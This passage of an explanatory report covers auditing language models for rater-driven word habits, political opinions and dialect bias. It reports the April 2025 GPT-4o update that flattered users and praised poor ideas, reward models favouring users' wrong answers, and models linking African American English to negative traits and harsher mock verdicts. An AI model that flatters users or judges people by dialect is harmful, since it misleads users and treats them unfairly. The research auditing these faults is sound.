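*Verbalized Sampling* estimates α from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which annotators rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. The paper uses 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and tests whether the more typical answer had the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate is 0.57 ± 0.07 with one pretrained model as the measure of typicality and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another. On the Bradley-Terry scale, an α of 0.57 means that raters would choose an answer about 60% of the time if its tokens were on average twice as probable as the other answer's.

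This is good evidence that the raters' choices were related to typicality, but familiarity may not fully explain them. Two answers can be equally correct while one is clearer or better organised. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites research showing that very improbable text is often incoherent, so raters who avoid it may be avoiding bad writing.

The estimate also doesn't match the formula, because the team estimated α from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 200-token answer, an α of 0.57 per token corresponds to about 0.003 for the whole text, which raises the exponent from 1 to only 1.01 with a penalty weight of 0.2. The bias could matter much more for short answers, such as the name of a US state, but the estimate alone doesn't show that the bias causes most of the repetition in long ones.

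Zhang and colleagues recommend asking a model for several answers at once, such as five jokes about coffee, along with the probability of each. In creative writing, this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking for one answer at a time. The stated probabilities may not cause the increase, though. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that the method did about as well as asking for many answers without probabilities, and sometimes worse.

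Other evidence suggests that models don't have to lose variety in post-training. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, cite a study in which training on preferences reduced variety in summaries but made no meaningful difference when models followed general instructions. They also trained four models on people's answers to three large surveys. Before this training, three of the models repeated themselves more than people did, typically by a factor of 1.6 to 2.9. With enough examples, all four came close to the human level. This training used people's own answers and no ratings, so the result doesn't show that training on preferences would preserve variety.

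### Why models overuse words such as "delve"

Researchers can also look for raters' influence by counting how often a model uses particular words before and after post-training. In abstracts on PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, "delves" rose from 0.21 uses per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in early 2024. The rise probably came from scientists using ChatGPT, but that doesn't explain why ChatGPT favoured the word.

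According to one popular theory, ChatGPT overuses "delve" because companies hired raters in African countries where the word is common in formal English. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, searched collections of text in several national varieties of English, including Nigerian English, and found no variety in which the overused words were especially frequent. But most of these collections contain only about a million words each. A word that appears less than once per million words in ordinary abstracts might not appear in them, so the search could easily have missed a difference.

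The overused words were much rarer in Wikipedia, news and older scientific abstracts than in ChatGPT's writing, so pretraining text is an unlikely explanation. The researchers also compared two versions of Llama 2 with the same design. The version with post-training predicted ChatGPT's abstracts much better than human ones, while the pretrained version predicted both about equally well. This points to post-training, but the comparison can't separate the effect of ratings from that of written examples.

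To test the ratings directly, the researchers asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without words from a list of 21 that ChatGPT overused. Participants showed no significant preference overall. When "delve" appeared in the first sentence, they preferred the other abstract, possibly because they had come to recognise the word as a sign of AI writing. The test also had a design problem, because the researchers had told ChatGPT to use particular words whether or not they suited the subject, which may have made those abstracts worse.

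Juzek and Ward (2025) improved on this design in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. They first had the pretrained and post-trained versions of a small Llama 3.2 model continue 9,853 PubMed abstracts. Use of "nuanced" rose from 0.6 per million words in the pretrained version to 51.4 in the post-trained version. The post-trained version used 814 words significantly more often than the pretrained version did, and it used 813 of those more often than the abstracts' human authors had.

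Next they generated thousands of abstracts with the post-trained model and selected 30 pairs. The two abstracts in each pair were similar in length, but one had many of these words and the other had few. They recruited 400 people from countries where English is widely used and companies often hire raters. About 90% were from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, with an average age of 30. After the researchers excluded 187 people, mostly for failing attention checks, 4,039 ratings remained. Participants chose the abstract with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time.

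Juzek and Ward report this preference as highly significant, but their main test treats every rating as independent even though each person gave up to 20. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs. Its estimate is also 52.4%, with a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 55% and includes 50%, which would mean no preference. When the wordier choice included "nuanced", the word with the largest increase, people chose it only 46.6% of the time.

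Even if the preference is real, it is very small compared with the change in the model. The formula turns a 52.4% preference into a more than 80-fold increase in a word's frequency only if the penalty weight is about 0.02, a tenth of the one in the worked example. Repeated rounds of training could explain some of the difference, but other causes probably contribute. The researchers had removed the most notorious words, including "delve", from the pairs, so the experiment doesn't show why models overuse that word.

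The study also can't show whether region matters, because it had no comparison group from Europe or North America. Juzek and Ward suggest that age may also matter, since raters tend to be young and most of the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. The task itself could also be responsible, since people skimming unfamiliar text may take certain words as a sign of quality. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that annotators under time pressure may rely on superficial features. An auditor could separate these explanations by giving the same pairs to people of different ages and regions, with and without a time limit.

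Written examples in the training data, rather than raters' preferences, may also explain a model's habits. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) found that names such as Elara and Elias kept recurring in stories from 20 models. On average, two characters picked at random from a model's stories had the same name 7.3% of the time. They cite Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one open model's many stories about a man named Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. If examples alone can produce a habit this specific, an auditor should search them before attributing a habit to raters.

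### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it excessively flattering. The model praised poor ideas and encouraged users' doubts and anger. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward, which had been keeping flattery under control. Users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so the new reward had probably made the problem worse. OpenAI presented this as its best assessment. It did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings, and the update had also changed how the model used memory and newer data.

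The formula shows how such a mistake can happen when a developer adds two rewards together and trains the model on their sum. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering answer 0.3 points below an honest one, and the reward from users' ratings scores it 0.5 points above. The sum favours flattery by 0.2 points. If the penalty weight is 0.2 and the model starts out equally likely to give either answer, it would flatter 73% of the time after training, compared with 18% under the main reward alone.

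OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the flattering update. The model did well on the usual tests, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured flattery. A trial that measures whether users like a model is unlikely to catch this fault, because it relies on the same reactions that may have caused the fault.

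Paid raters may be less vulnerable to flattery, since it isn't aimed at them. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, outsiders chose the more agreeable answer about half the time. Language models acting as judges, including GPT-4o, chose it roughly 75–85% of the time. Replacing users with AI judges could therefore make the problem worse.

Newer reward models still have a related fault. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong answer suggested by the user. The models preferred the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. The technique that reduced length bias did not work well here, because it also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right.

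## Comparing a model's opinions with those of a population

Many questions about politics and values have no correct answer, so auditors often compare a model's answers with opinion surveys. These surveys record how a population answered and how the answers differed between groups.

### From survey questions to a score

The best-known test of this kind is OpinionQA, which Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans, along with the answers of 60 groups, such as Democrats and people aged 65 or over. They gave each question to a model and recorded the probability of "A", "B" and so on as the next token. They left out the option to refuse, scaled the other probabilities to add up to 100%, and compared the resulting distribution of answers with each group's.

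Their measure is the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other. Moving all the answers one option along costs 1, and moving a tenth of them costs 0.1. For a question with *N* options, the score is

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{W}{N - 1}$$

where *W* is the distance. The final score is the average over all questions, and 1 means a perfect match. This measure takes the order of the options into account. If everyone in a survey worries "a great deal" about something, a model that always answers "a fair amount" scores higher than one that always answers "not at all". A measure that ignored order would treat both as equally wrong.

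Suppose a survey asks how much people worry about crime, and the public consists of two groups of equal size:

| | A great deal | A fair amount | Not much | Not at all | Similarity to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 20% | 50% | 20% | 10% | 1.00 |
| Group A | 35% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 0.88 |
| Group B | 5% | 50% | 30% | 15% | 0.88 |
| Single-answer model | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.80 |
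| Random model | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.87 |

To turn the single-answer model's distribution into the public's, we move 20% of its answers one step left, 20% one step right and 10% two steps right. The distance is 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6, so the similarity is 1 − 0.6/3 = 0.80.

If we number the options from 1 to 4, this model's average answer is 2.0 and the public's is 2.2. The model's similarity score is 0.82 with Group A and 0.78 with Group B, while the two groups score 0.77 with each other. By this measure, the model is closer to each group than the groups are to each other, even though half the people in each group gave an answer that the model never gives.

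The random model's answers don't depend on the question, but it still scores higher than the single-answer model. Auditors should therefore report what random guessing would score and look at the distributions as well as the averages.

### OpinionQA and human feedback

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all now outdated. Each of the 60 groups was closer in its opinions to the American public than any model was. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats were from Republicans on climate change.

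The pretrained models came closest to people with lower incomes and moderate views. OpenAI's models tuned on human feedback came closest to liberal, educated and wealthy people. The scores for two OpenAI models show what this shift involved:

| Model | Very conservative | Conservative | Moderate | Liberal | Very liberal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci (pretrained) | 0.772 | 0.773 | 0.792 | 0.774 | 0.768 |
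| text-davinci-003 (tuned) | 0.661 | 0.683 | 0.705 | 0.721 | 0.711 |

The tuned model was further than the untuned model from every group, including liberals. Liberals were the closest group to the tuned model because its score fell by only 0.05 for them, compared with 0.11 for very conservative people.

The tuned model typically assigned more than 99% of the probability to one option, as preference collapse would predict. For example, it approved of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time, although that view is common rather than unanimous among Democrats. Pretrained models usually spread probability more evenly across the options, so their higher scores may partly have the same cause as the random model's.

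The groups whose opinions were closest to those of OpenAI's tuned models resembled the contractors who rated InstructGPT, but the evidence that raters caused the shift is mixed. The opinions of people aged 65 or over, widowed people and frequent churchgoers were far from those of all the models. Hardly any of OpenAI's contractors were 65 or over, but the pretrained models, which had no raters, showed the same gap. The opinions of AI21's tuned model also stayed close to those of AI21's pretrained models. The lean also varied by topic, and text-davinci-003 was closest to conservatives on religion.

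Telling a model to answer as a member of a group usually brought its answers slightly closer to that group's. The improvement was about the same for most groups, so the model still matched some groups better than others.

### GlobalOpinionQA and the language of the question

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the method to other countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. Their test, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey. They used the Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares the probabilities option by option and ignores the order of the options.

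Researchers at Anthropic tested one of the company's models. Its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Most of its training text was in English, and most of its raters were North Americans. But the amount of training on human feedback made little difference to whose opinions it resembled, so the raters may not have been the main cause of the resemblance.

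The model's answers were again less varied than people's. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35%. In the surveys, 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose the economy.

The researchers then asked the model how someone from a particular country would respond. Its answers moved towards that country's but sometimes overshot, so a higher similarity score can hide a stereotype. Asked to answer as a Russian, the model gave a probability of 74% to the answer that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, which about 31% of Russians chose. It gave 0.5% to "morally acceptable", which 42% of Russians chose.

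A prompt of this kind measures the model's estimate of other people's opinions, which can be wrong even if the model does not lean either way itself. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) reports that, when asked to predict polls during the 2024 US election, many models put Kamala Harris's favourable rating at 60–80% or more when the polls were nearly even. Errors for Donald Trump were smaller and went in both directions. The paper suggests skewed training data as one possible reason.

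Durmus and colleagues also had the model translate the questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, and native speakers on the team checked the translations. Asking in these languages did not make the model's answers most similar to those of the people who speak them. Its answers in Russian, for example, stayed closer to American and Canadian opinion than to Russian opinion.

### The objection to multiple-choice tests

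Few users ask a chatbot multiple-choice questions. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues examined whether we can learn anything about ordinary use from a model's answers to such questions. They used the Political Compass Test, an online quiz with 62 statements such as "all authority should be questioned". Each statement has four response options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option.

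Ten of 12 earlier papers that gave this test to language models instructed the models to pick an option. When Röttger and colleagues left out that instruction, five of ten models gave at most one valid answer each, and the model with the most valid answers gave them 76% of the time. In 63 of 100 invalid answers they examined, the model had argued for both sides. Researchers who force a choice are therefore measuring behavior that models often don't show by default.

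Small changes in wording also affected the models' answers. The researchers put the questions to Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 in ten wordings, for example replacing "opinion" with "view". Both models stayed in the left-wing, libertarian quarter of the quiz's chart, but each moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 statements.

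Finally, the researchers asked for free text, such as a blog post taking a clear stance. On about a third of the statements, the models mostly agreed in the multiple-choice version and mostly disagreed in free text. The reverse never happened. This suggests that the format changed how readily the models agreed with statements in general, which a careless auditor could mistake for a change in political views. Because the free-text prompts required a stance, they were only somewhat closer to ordinary use than the multiple-choice version.

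Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models with realistic user requests, trying many wordings, and limiting claims to the setting tested. Other researchers have replied that comparisons between models are more reliable than any one model's position. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, cites Sakhawat and colleagues' finding that the choice of model explained over 90% of the variation in answers and the phrasing under 2%. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass Test by citing Rozado's finding that models lean the same way on many different questionnaires. But agreement between questionnaires doesn't show that any of them predicts how models behave outside questionnaires.

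### Political lean in current models

Barmettler tested that prediction in Switzerland. He gave 66 models a questionnaire that 184 members of the Swiss parliament had also answered. As in earlier studies, the models leaned left, with little difference between Chinese and Western ones. Eight leading models generally agreed less with a party the further right it was, with an average rank correlation of −0.77.

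He then gave leading models the official summaries of 48 real referendums and asked them to vote yes or no. The average correlation between a party's position and the models' agreement with its recommendations was now +0.34, and most models agreed most with centrist or centre-right parties. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict its votes, although eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

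However, some models may have reproduced results from their training data. The referendums took place between March 2021 and March 2026, and the prompts included the dates. GPT-5.4's answers matched the winning side in 47 of the 48 referendums, including 12 of the 13 closest. A model that reproduced the results would look centrist if centrist parties had usually backed the winning side. To rule this out, an auditor would need to ask about referendums that have not yet happened.

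Two other models had a different bias, towards voting no. Grok voted no on 45 referendums and Mistral on 40, and each did so at similar rates for progressive and conservative proposals. An auditor who tested only progressive proposals would have concluded that both models were right-wing.

Language also affected some models much more than others. GPT-5.4 gave consistent answers across German, French, Italian and Romansh 98% of the time, but Mistral did so only 50% of the time.

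Free conversation offers another way to check questionnaire results. *PoliticsBench* (2026) had eight models play roles in 20 scenarios and scored their replies from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39, and Grok's average did not differ significantly from zero. No model's score moved more than 8.5 points over the conversation. The left lean therefore appears outside multiple-choice questions too, but the Swiss votes suggest it may not carry over to decisions about specific laws.

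### The opinions of reward models

Reward models score every answer and cannot refuse, so auditors can test them without forcing a choice. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) had seven open reward models score each possible answer to survey questions, then converted the scores into probabilities.

The reward models differed in how closely they matched people's opinions overall, but the ranking of groups from closest to furthest was similar across models. The average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.67 across all groups and 0.91 for income groups. The models were closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education. This is nearly the opposite of what Santurkar and colleagues found for OpenAI's tuned models, so we can't assume that a tuned model leans the same way as reward models generally do.

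The conversion to probabilities may explain part of this result. If a reward model's scores barely differ, each option gets about the same probability, as with the random model in the crime example. The reward model would then appear closest to the groups whose answers are most evenly spread. Elle's rankings are good evidence that these models share a pattern, but weaker evidence that they reward Southern opinions.

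Elle also added a description of a group to the prompt and found no evidence that this moved the scores towards the group's views.

### The companies' own tests

AI companies have political as well as commercial reasons to look neutral. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic was promoting its neutrality as the Trump administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI". In late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published neutrality tests that use written answers instead of survey options.

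For OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the company wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, each in five versions from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- inflaming it
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than the other
- refusing without good reason

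On a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), the older models GPT-4o and o3 scored 0.107 and 0.138, respectively. GPT-5's scores were about 30% lower. Emotional questions from a liberal viewpoint biased the answers more than emotional questions from a conservative one did.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. Most conversations aren't about politics, so this figure doesn't measure how often political answers are biased.

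Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one to argue for a Democratic policy and one to argue for a Republican policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether each model's two answers were equally helpful and thorough. The scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5, and 66% for Llama 4.

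This comparison was not entirely equal because Anthropic ran its own models with the standing instructions from its app, which tell Claude to be even-handed, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any. The results for some models also depended on the grader. As graders, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 agreed on 92% of pairs, but Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that they differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a polite, neutral answer that had not done what the user asked.

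Anthropic still uses this test, most recently in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. But neither company's test compares a model with a population. A model could argue equally well for both parties on request and still choose left-leaning answers in a survey.

### Asking more kinds of people

If narrow groups of raters give models narrow opinions, one remedy is to recruit raters more widely. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples meant to match the British and American populations. The participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 models, many about values or controversial subjects, and rated the answers by their own standards. All of them spoke English, and the group was still disproportionately White, Western and educated.

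The choice of raters affected which models ranked highest. Llama 7B ranked seven places lower among participants from Asia than overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among those from Africa. Some of these differences are due to chance, because rankings also varied considerably between random samples of 100 people.

Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting different groups choose one model for everyone. Models chosen by 100 White Americans suited the American sample as a whole slightly better than those chosen by 100 representative Americans, but they suited non-White participants worse. That difference would not show up in an overall satisfaction score. Even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice among four models, compared with 25% if the choice were random.

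A diverse group of raters can't express its preferences if all the answers it can choose from are alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* investigates this problem with a survey of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For everyday requests, participants chose between answers that reflected different values, such as religious or secular advice about grief. The researchers then had 21 models answer the same requests freely.

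People's choices varied widely within every country. In English, nearly all the models favoured secular values and self-expression over tradition and security, and only 41% of people had preferences in the range the models covered. Models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, but less strongly. Some gave more traditional answers in Hindi. This differs from the 2023 result for Russian, Chinese and Turkish, perhaps because the models, languages and type of question were all different.

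When a model wrote four answers independently, at least one reflected traditional values only 15% of the time. Asking it to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. When models were then trained to favour particular values, those trained on PRISM's original answers did little better than chance, while those trained on the deliberately varied answers beat the untrained version about 70–90% of the time. GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and judged the results, so the experiment shows that varied answers make preferences easier to learn. It doesn't show that human raters would make the same choices.

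The team used this method to collect Community Alignment, the five-country preference dataset described earlier, which contains 233,319 comparisons. Two thirds of them are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see where raters disagree, which was impossible with most of InstructGPT's data. PRISM covers many more countries, but 99% of its comparisons are in English.

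### Match the public, stay neutral or show several views

Researchers and companies disagree about how a model should answer questions that divide people. Matching the population's spread of opinions makes sense when a model stands in for survey respondents, because a simulated public with only one opinion is useless, but it makes less sense for a chatbot. A chatbot that matched the public in the crime example would tell one user in five that it worries a great deal and one in ten that it doesn't worry at all, and each user would see only one opinion. Matching a population also means reproducing its prejudices, and Santurkar and colleagues warn developers against treating their score as a target.

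A second aim is neutrality, which limits a company's influence over millions of users. But what counts as neutral depends on the country, and Anthropic's test mostly covers American politics. Neutral answers can also be unhelpful. PRISM participants gave lower ratings to refusals and to phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions". These ratings alone can't show whether neutrality is the right aim, though, because people may also like answers that mislead them or harm others.

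The third aim is to present several views so that users can compare arguments and decide for themselves. Someone still has to choose which views to include and how much space to give each. Giving equal space to both sides of a factual question can mislead users if the evidence strongly supports one side. Anthropic combines this aim with neutrality. It wants Claude to keep its opinions to itself unless asked, stay accurate, and present several perspectives where there is no factual or moral consensus.

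The right test depends on whether the aim is a neutral model or one that matches the public's opinions. A model that explains both sides and declines to choose is acting as a neutral assistant should, but its answer is invalid on the Political Compass Test. OpenAI's test would penalize a model that matched the public's answers perfectly, because the model would be presenting political opinions as its own.

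## Testing whether dialect changes how a model judges the speaker

To test for dialect bias, an auditor changes the dialect of a text while keeping its meaning the same, then checks whether the model's judgement of the writer changes. For example, a model might rate a job applicant lower because she writes "I be working late" instead of "I usually work late". Surveys and neutrality tests would miss this bias if the model gave balanced answers about politics, because they measure only the views a model expresses.

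### From recorded voices to written pairs

Sociolinguists, who study how language varies between social groups, faced a similar problem because people may hide their prejudices or be unaware of them. In Montreal in 1960, Wallace Lambert and colleagues had bilingual speakers record the same passage in French and in English. Listeners rated the speaker's personality in each recording without knowing that they were hearing the same people twice. Since the speaker and the passage stayed the same, a consistent difference in the ratings had to come from the language. This method is called a matched guise test because each speaker appears in two guises. Researchers have since used it for dialects and accents.

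In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted the test to language models. They put a text in African American English (AAE) into an unfinished sentence such as "a person who says … tends to be" and recorded the probability the model assigned to next words such as "lazy" or "intelligent". Then they did the same with a translation into Standard American English (SAE). The prompt never mentioned race. Because small changes in wording can affect a model's predictions, they averaged the results over several versions of the sentence.

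An auditor can also ask the model for a rating or a decision. Probabilities reveal shifts too small to change the answer, but many companies don't disclose them for their commercial models. Even with GPT-4, Hofmann and colleagues could not get the probabilities of all the words they needed.

The auditor also chooses whether the two texts must have the same meaning. Matching their meaning isolates the effect of dialect, because otherwise the auditor can't tell whether dialect or topic caused a difference. Unmatched texts are closer to real use, though, since people who speak different dialects also tend to write about different things, and software that screens applicants' social media posts would respond to both dialect and topic. Hofmann and colleagues tested both kinds and got broadly consistent results.

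### Scoring the pairs

The preprint of the study, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), gives the score for a word *x* over *n* matched pairs as

$$q(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(x \mid \text{AAE text}_i)}{P(x \mid \text{SAE text}_i)}$$

A positive score means the model associates the word more with AAE. How common a word is overall doesn't affect the score, because the ratio compares the same word in both cases.

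For ratings, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, use a paired effect size called Cohen's *d*:

$$d = \frac{\text{average of (SAE rating − AAE rating)}}{\text{standard deviation of those differences}}$$

By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Here is an invented example with four pairs, in which a model gives the probability of "lazy" and also rates each text for laziness from 1 to 5:

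| Pair | "Lazy" after AAE | "Lazy" after SAE | Log ratio | AAE rating | SAE rating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.69 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 1.10 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.3% | 0.4% | −0.29 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The average log ratio is 0.38, so "lazy" is typically about 46% more probable after the AAE text. The average difference in ratings is −0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.58, so *d* is −0.87. The difference is negative because the AAE texts got higher ratings for laziness.

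Cohen's *d* depends on how consistent the differences are as well as how big. Suppose a model rates the AAE text one point worse in a quarter of pairs and gives both texts the same rating in the rest. The size of *d* is then 0.58, a medium effect, although three quarters of the pairs show no difference. Auditors should therefore report the average gap in points too.

Differences in opposite directions cancel out in *d*, so Kondapally and colleagues also report the average size of the difference regardless of direction. If a model's ratings vary at random, this average will be above zero even without any dialect bias. The researchers reduced this noise by asking for each rating five times and keeping the most common answer. An auditor could measure the remaining noise by having the model rate the same SAE text in two separate sets of runs and comparing the results.

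### Traits, jobs and verdicts

Hofmann and colleagues used 2,019 AAE tweets with SAE translations, plus a sample of 2,000 AAE and SAE tweets with unrelated content. They tested 12 models, all now outdated. Only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been trained on human feedback; the other ten were versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5.

Hofmann and colleagues took their trait adjectives from the Princeton Trilogy, a series of studies from 1933, 1951 and 1969 in which Americans chose the words that best described various ethnic groups. Other researchers repeated the exercise in 2012. To measure overt bias, Hofmann and colleagues asked the models explicitly about Black people. To measure covert bias, they gave the models only the tweets. The table shows the five strongest associations in each case.

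| | African Americans, named | Writers of AAE, race not named |
|---|---|---|
| People, 1933 | lazy, ignorant, musical, religious, stupid | |
| People, 2012 | loud, loyal, musical, religious, aggressive | |
| GPT-2 | dirty, suspicious, radical, persistent, aggressive | dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy |
| GPT-4 | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

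GPT-4's answers about African Americans were more favourable than any recorded in the human studies, but its associations with African American English were entirely negative. The models' associations with the dialect most resembled the answers people gave about African Americans in 1933. For GPT-3.5, agreement with the 1933 answers was 0.47 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.23 for the 2012 answers and about 0.16 by chance.

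Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the models' covert stereotypes are more negative than any that experiments have recorded in people. But the people answered questions about a named group, while the models judged unlabelled tweets. People may give harsher answers when they hear a dialect than when a researcher asks them about race. In an earlier experiment that the study cites, listeners judged a Black speaker who gave an alibi to be more criminal and less trustworthy when the speaker used AAE. To show that models' stereotypes are more negative than people's, researchers would have to test both on the same texts.

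The researchers also had models match the writers of the tweets to 84 occupations. The average score was −0.046, so the typical occupation was about 4.5% less probable after an AAE text. Psychologist, professor and economist were least associated with AAE, while cook, soldier and guard were among the most associated. Occupations that scored 0.1 higher had about 0.8 points less prestige on a scale from 1 to 9. The scores explained 19% of the variation in prestige.

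However, the link with prestige was much weaker for GPT-3.5 than for the average model. In the preprint, the slope for GPT-3.5 was −0.9, which was not statistically significant, compared with −8.2 for GPT-2. GPT-3.5 strongly associated AAE with jobs in music and entertainment, some of which are prestigious. The researchers could not run this test on GPT-4.

Finally, they simulated trials in which the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant. When the charge was an unspecified crime, the models convicted 68.7% of AAE writers and 62.1% of SAE writers. When the prompt stated that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, the models sentenced 27.7% of AAE writers and 22.8% of SAE writers to death rather than life.

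The tweets had nothing to do with any crime, so the dialect should not have mattered. But the researchers only compared the probabilities of two verdicts, so a model could not respond that a tweet is no evidence of guilt. The experiment therefore shows which verdict the models favor when they have to choose, but not how often a chatbot would agree to pass sentence.

Hofmann and colleagues also tested whether models respond negatively to any unusual text. The models' responses to random errors and to other dialects, such as Appalachian English, could not adequately explain the results. Each of eight features of African American English, including "be" for habitual actions and "finna" for something about to happen, produced stereotyped associations on its own. Texts with more of these features produced stronger associations.

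### What human feedback changed

Larger models were better at predicting AAE text and less biased when a prompt named Black people, but they had more covert bias, meaning bias in response to the dialect when the prompt didn't mention race. A model can therefore predict a dialect well and still stereotype its speakers.

To study the effect of human feedback, the researchers compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, the same two models that Santurkar and colleagues used for political opinions. They measured how much more strongly each model associated Black people or AAE with the 1933 stereotypes than with other adjectives. The overt score, for prompts that named the group, fell from 0.135 to −0.119, so GPT-3.5 associated Black people less strongly with the old stereotypes than with other adjectives. The covert score, for AAE, did not change significantly, going from 0.153 to 0.187. The adjectives GPT-3.5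 associated with AAE were also about as unfavourable as GPT-3's, at −1.03 compared with −1.15 on a scale from −2 to 2.

This is good evidence that feedback improved the overt answers without fixing the covert ones. The increase in covert bias could be due to chance, since the test used only nine prompts for each model, so it is weak evidence that feedback made that bias worse. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers train models to avoid overt racism because it is well known, but don't give them examples that teach equal treatment of AAE and SAE.

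### Rating two texts side by side

Hofmann and colleagues tested each text separately, but an employer who asks a model to choose between applicants will often give it several texts at once. Kondapally and colleagues compared the two approaches using the same 2,019 pairs of tweets. They had DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and a small GPT-4 model rate the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits in six opposing pairs, such as intelligence and stupidity.

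When the models rated each tweet separately, they generally rated SAE versions higher on positive traits and lower on negative ones. Most effects were small or medium. For articulation, *d* was between 0.59 and 0.69, which is what would result if the SAE version scored one point higher in between a quarter and a third of pairs and the two versions tied in the rest. For determination, *d* was below 0.2.

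Most of the effects grew when the models rated both versions together. DeepSeek-V3's effect sizes rose by about half on average, and the number of traits with an effect above 0.5 increased from 8 to 11 out of 12. The result may not hold for every model, because other versions of Llama did not consistently show more bias in this setting.

Side-by-side ratings are closer to how companies use models to rank people, as Kondapally and colleagues argue, but real applicants don't submit the same answer in two dialects. When two texts have the same meaning, dialect is almost the only thing that can make a model rate them differently. In a real shortlist, differences in content might matter more. An auditor could test this by writing a strong and a weak answer to an interview question in each dialect, then counting how often the model still prefers the strong answer when only that one is in AAE.

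When models rated tweets separately, dialect had the largest effects on ratings of articulation, incoherence and unsophistication. The prompts asked about the tweet's content rather than its writer, so casual spelling might partly explain a low rating for sophistication, but it less easily explains a higher rating for laziness.

The researchers then tried to reduce the bias in Llama by fine-tuning it to give each AAE tweet the rating it had given the SAE version. This reduced the bias for only half of the traits when the model rated tweets separately. In side-by-side ratings, the bias shrank for four traits and grew for eight. Instructing the models to be fair also reduced bias in many cases, but the results varied between runs.

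The training target was a single number for each trait, so a model could learn to produce that number while still associating the dialect with the trait. Using the SAE ratings as the target also assumes those ratings were right. The researchers chose them because they were less negative, and say they do not regard SAE as the norm.

### Separating race from prestige

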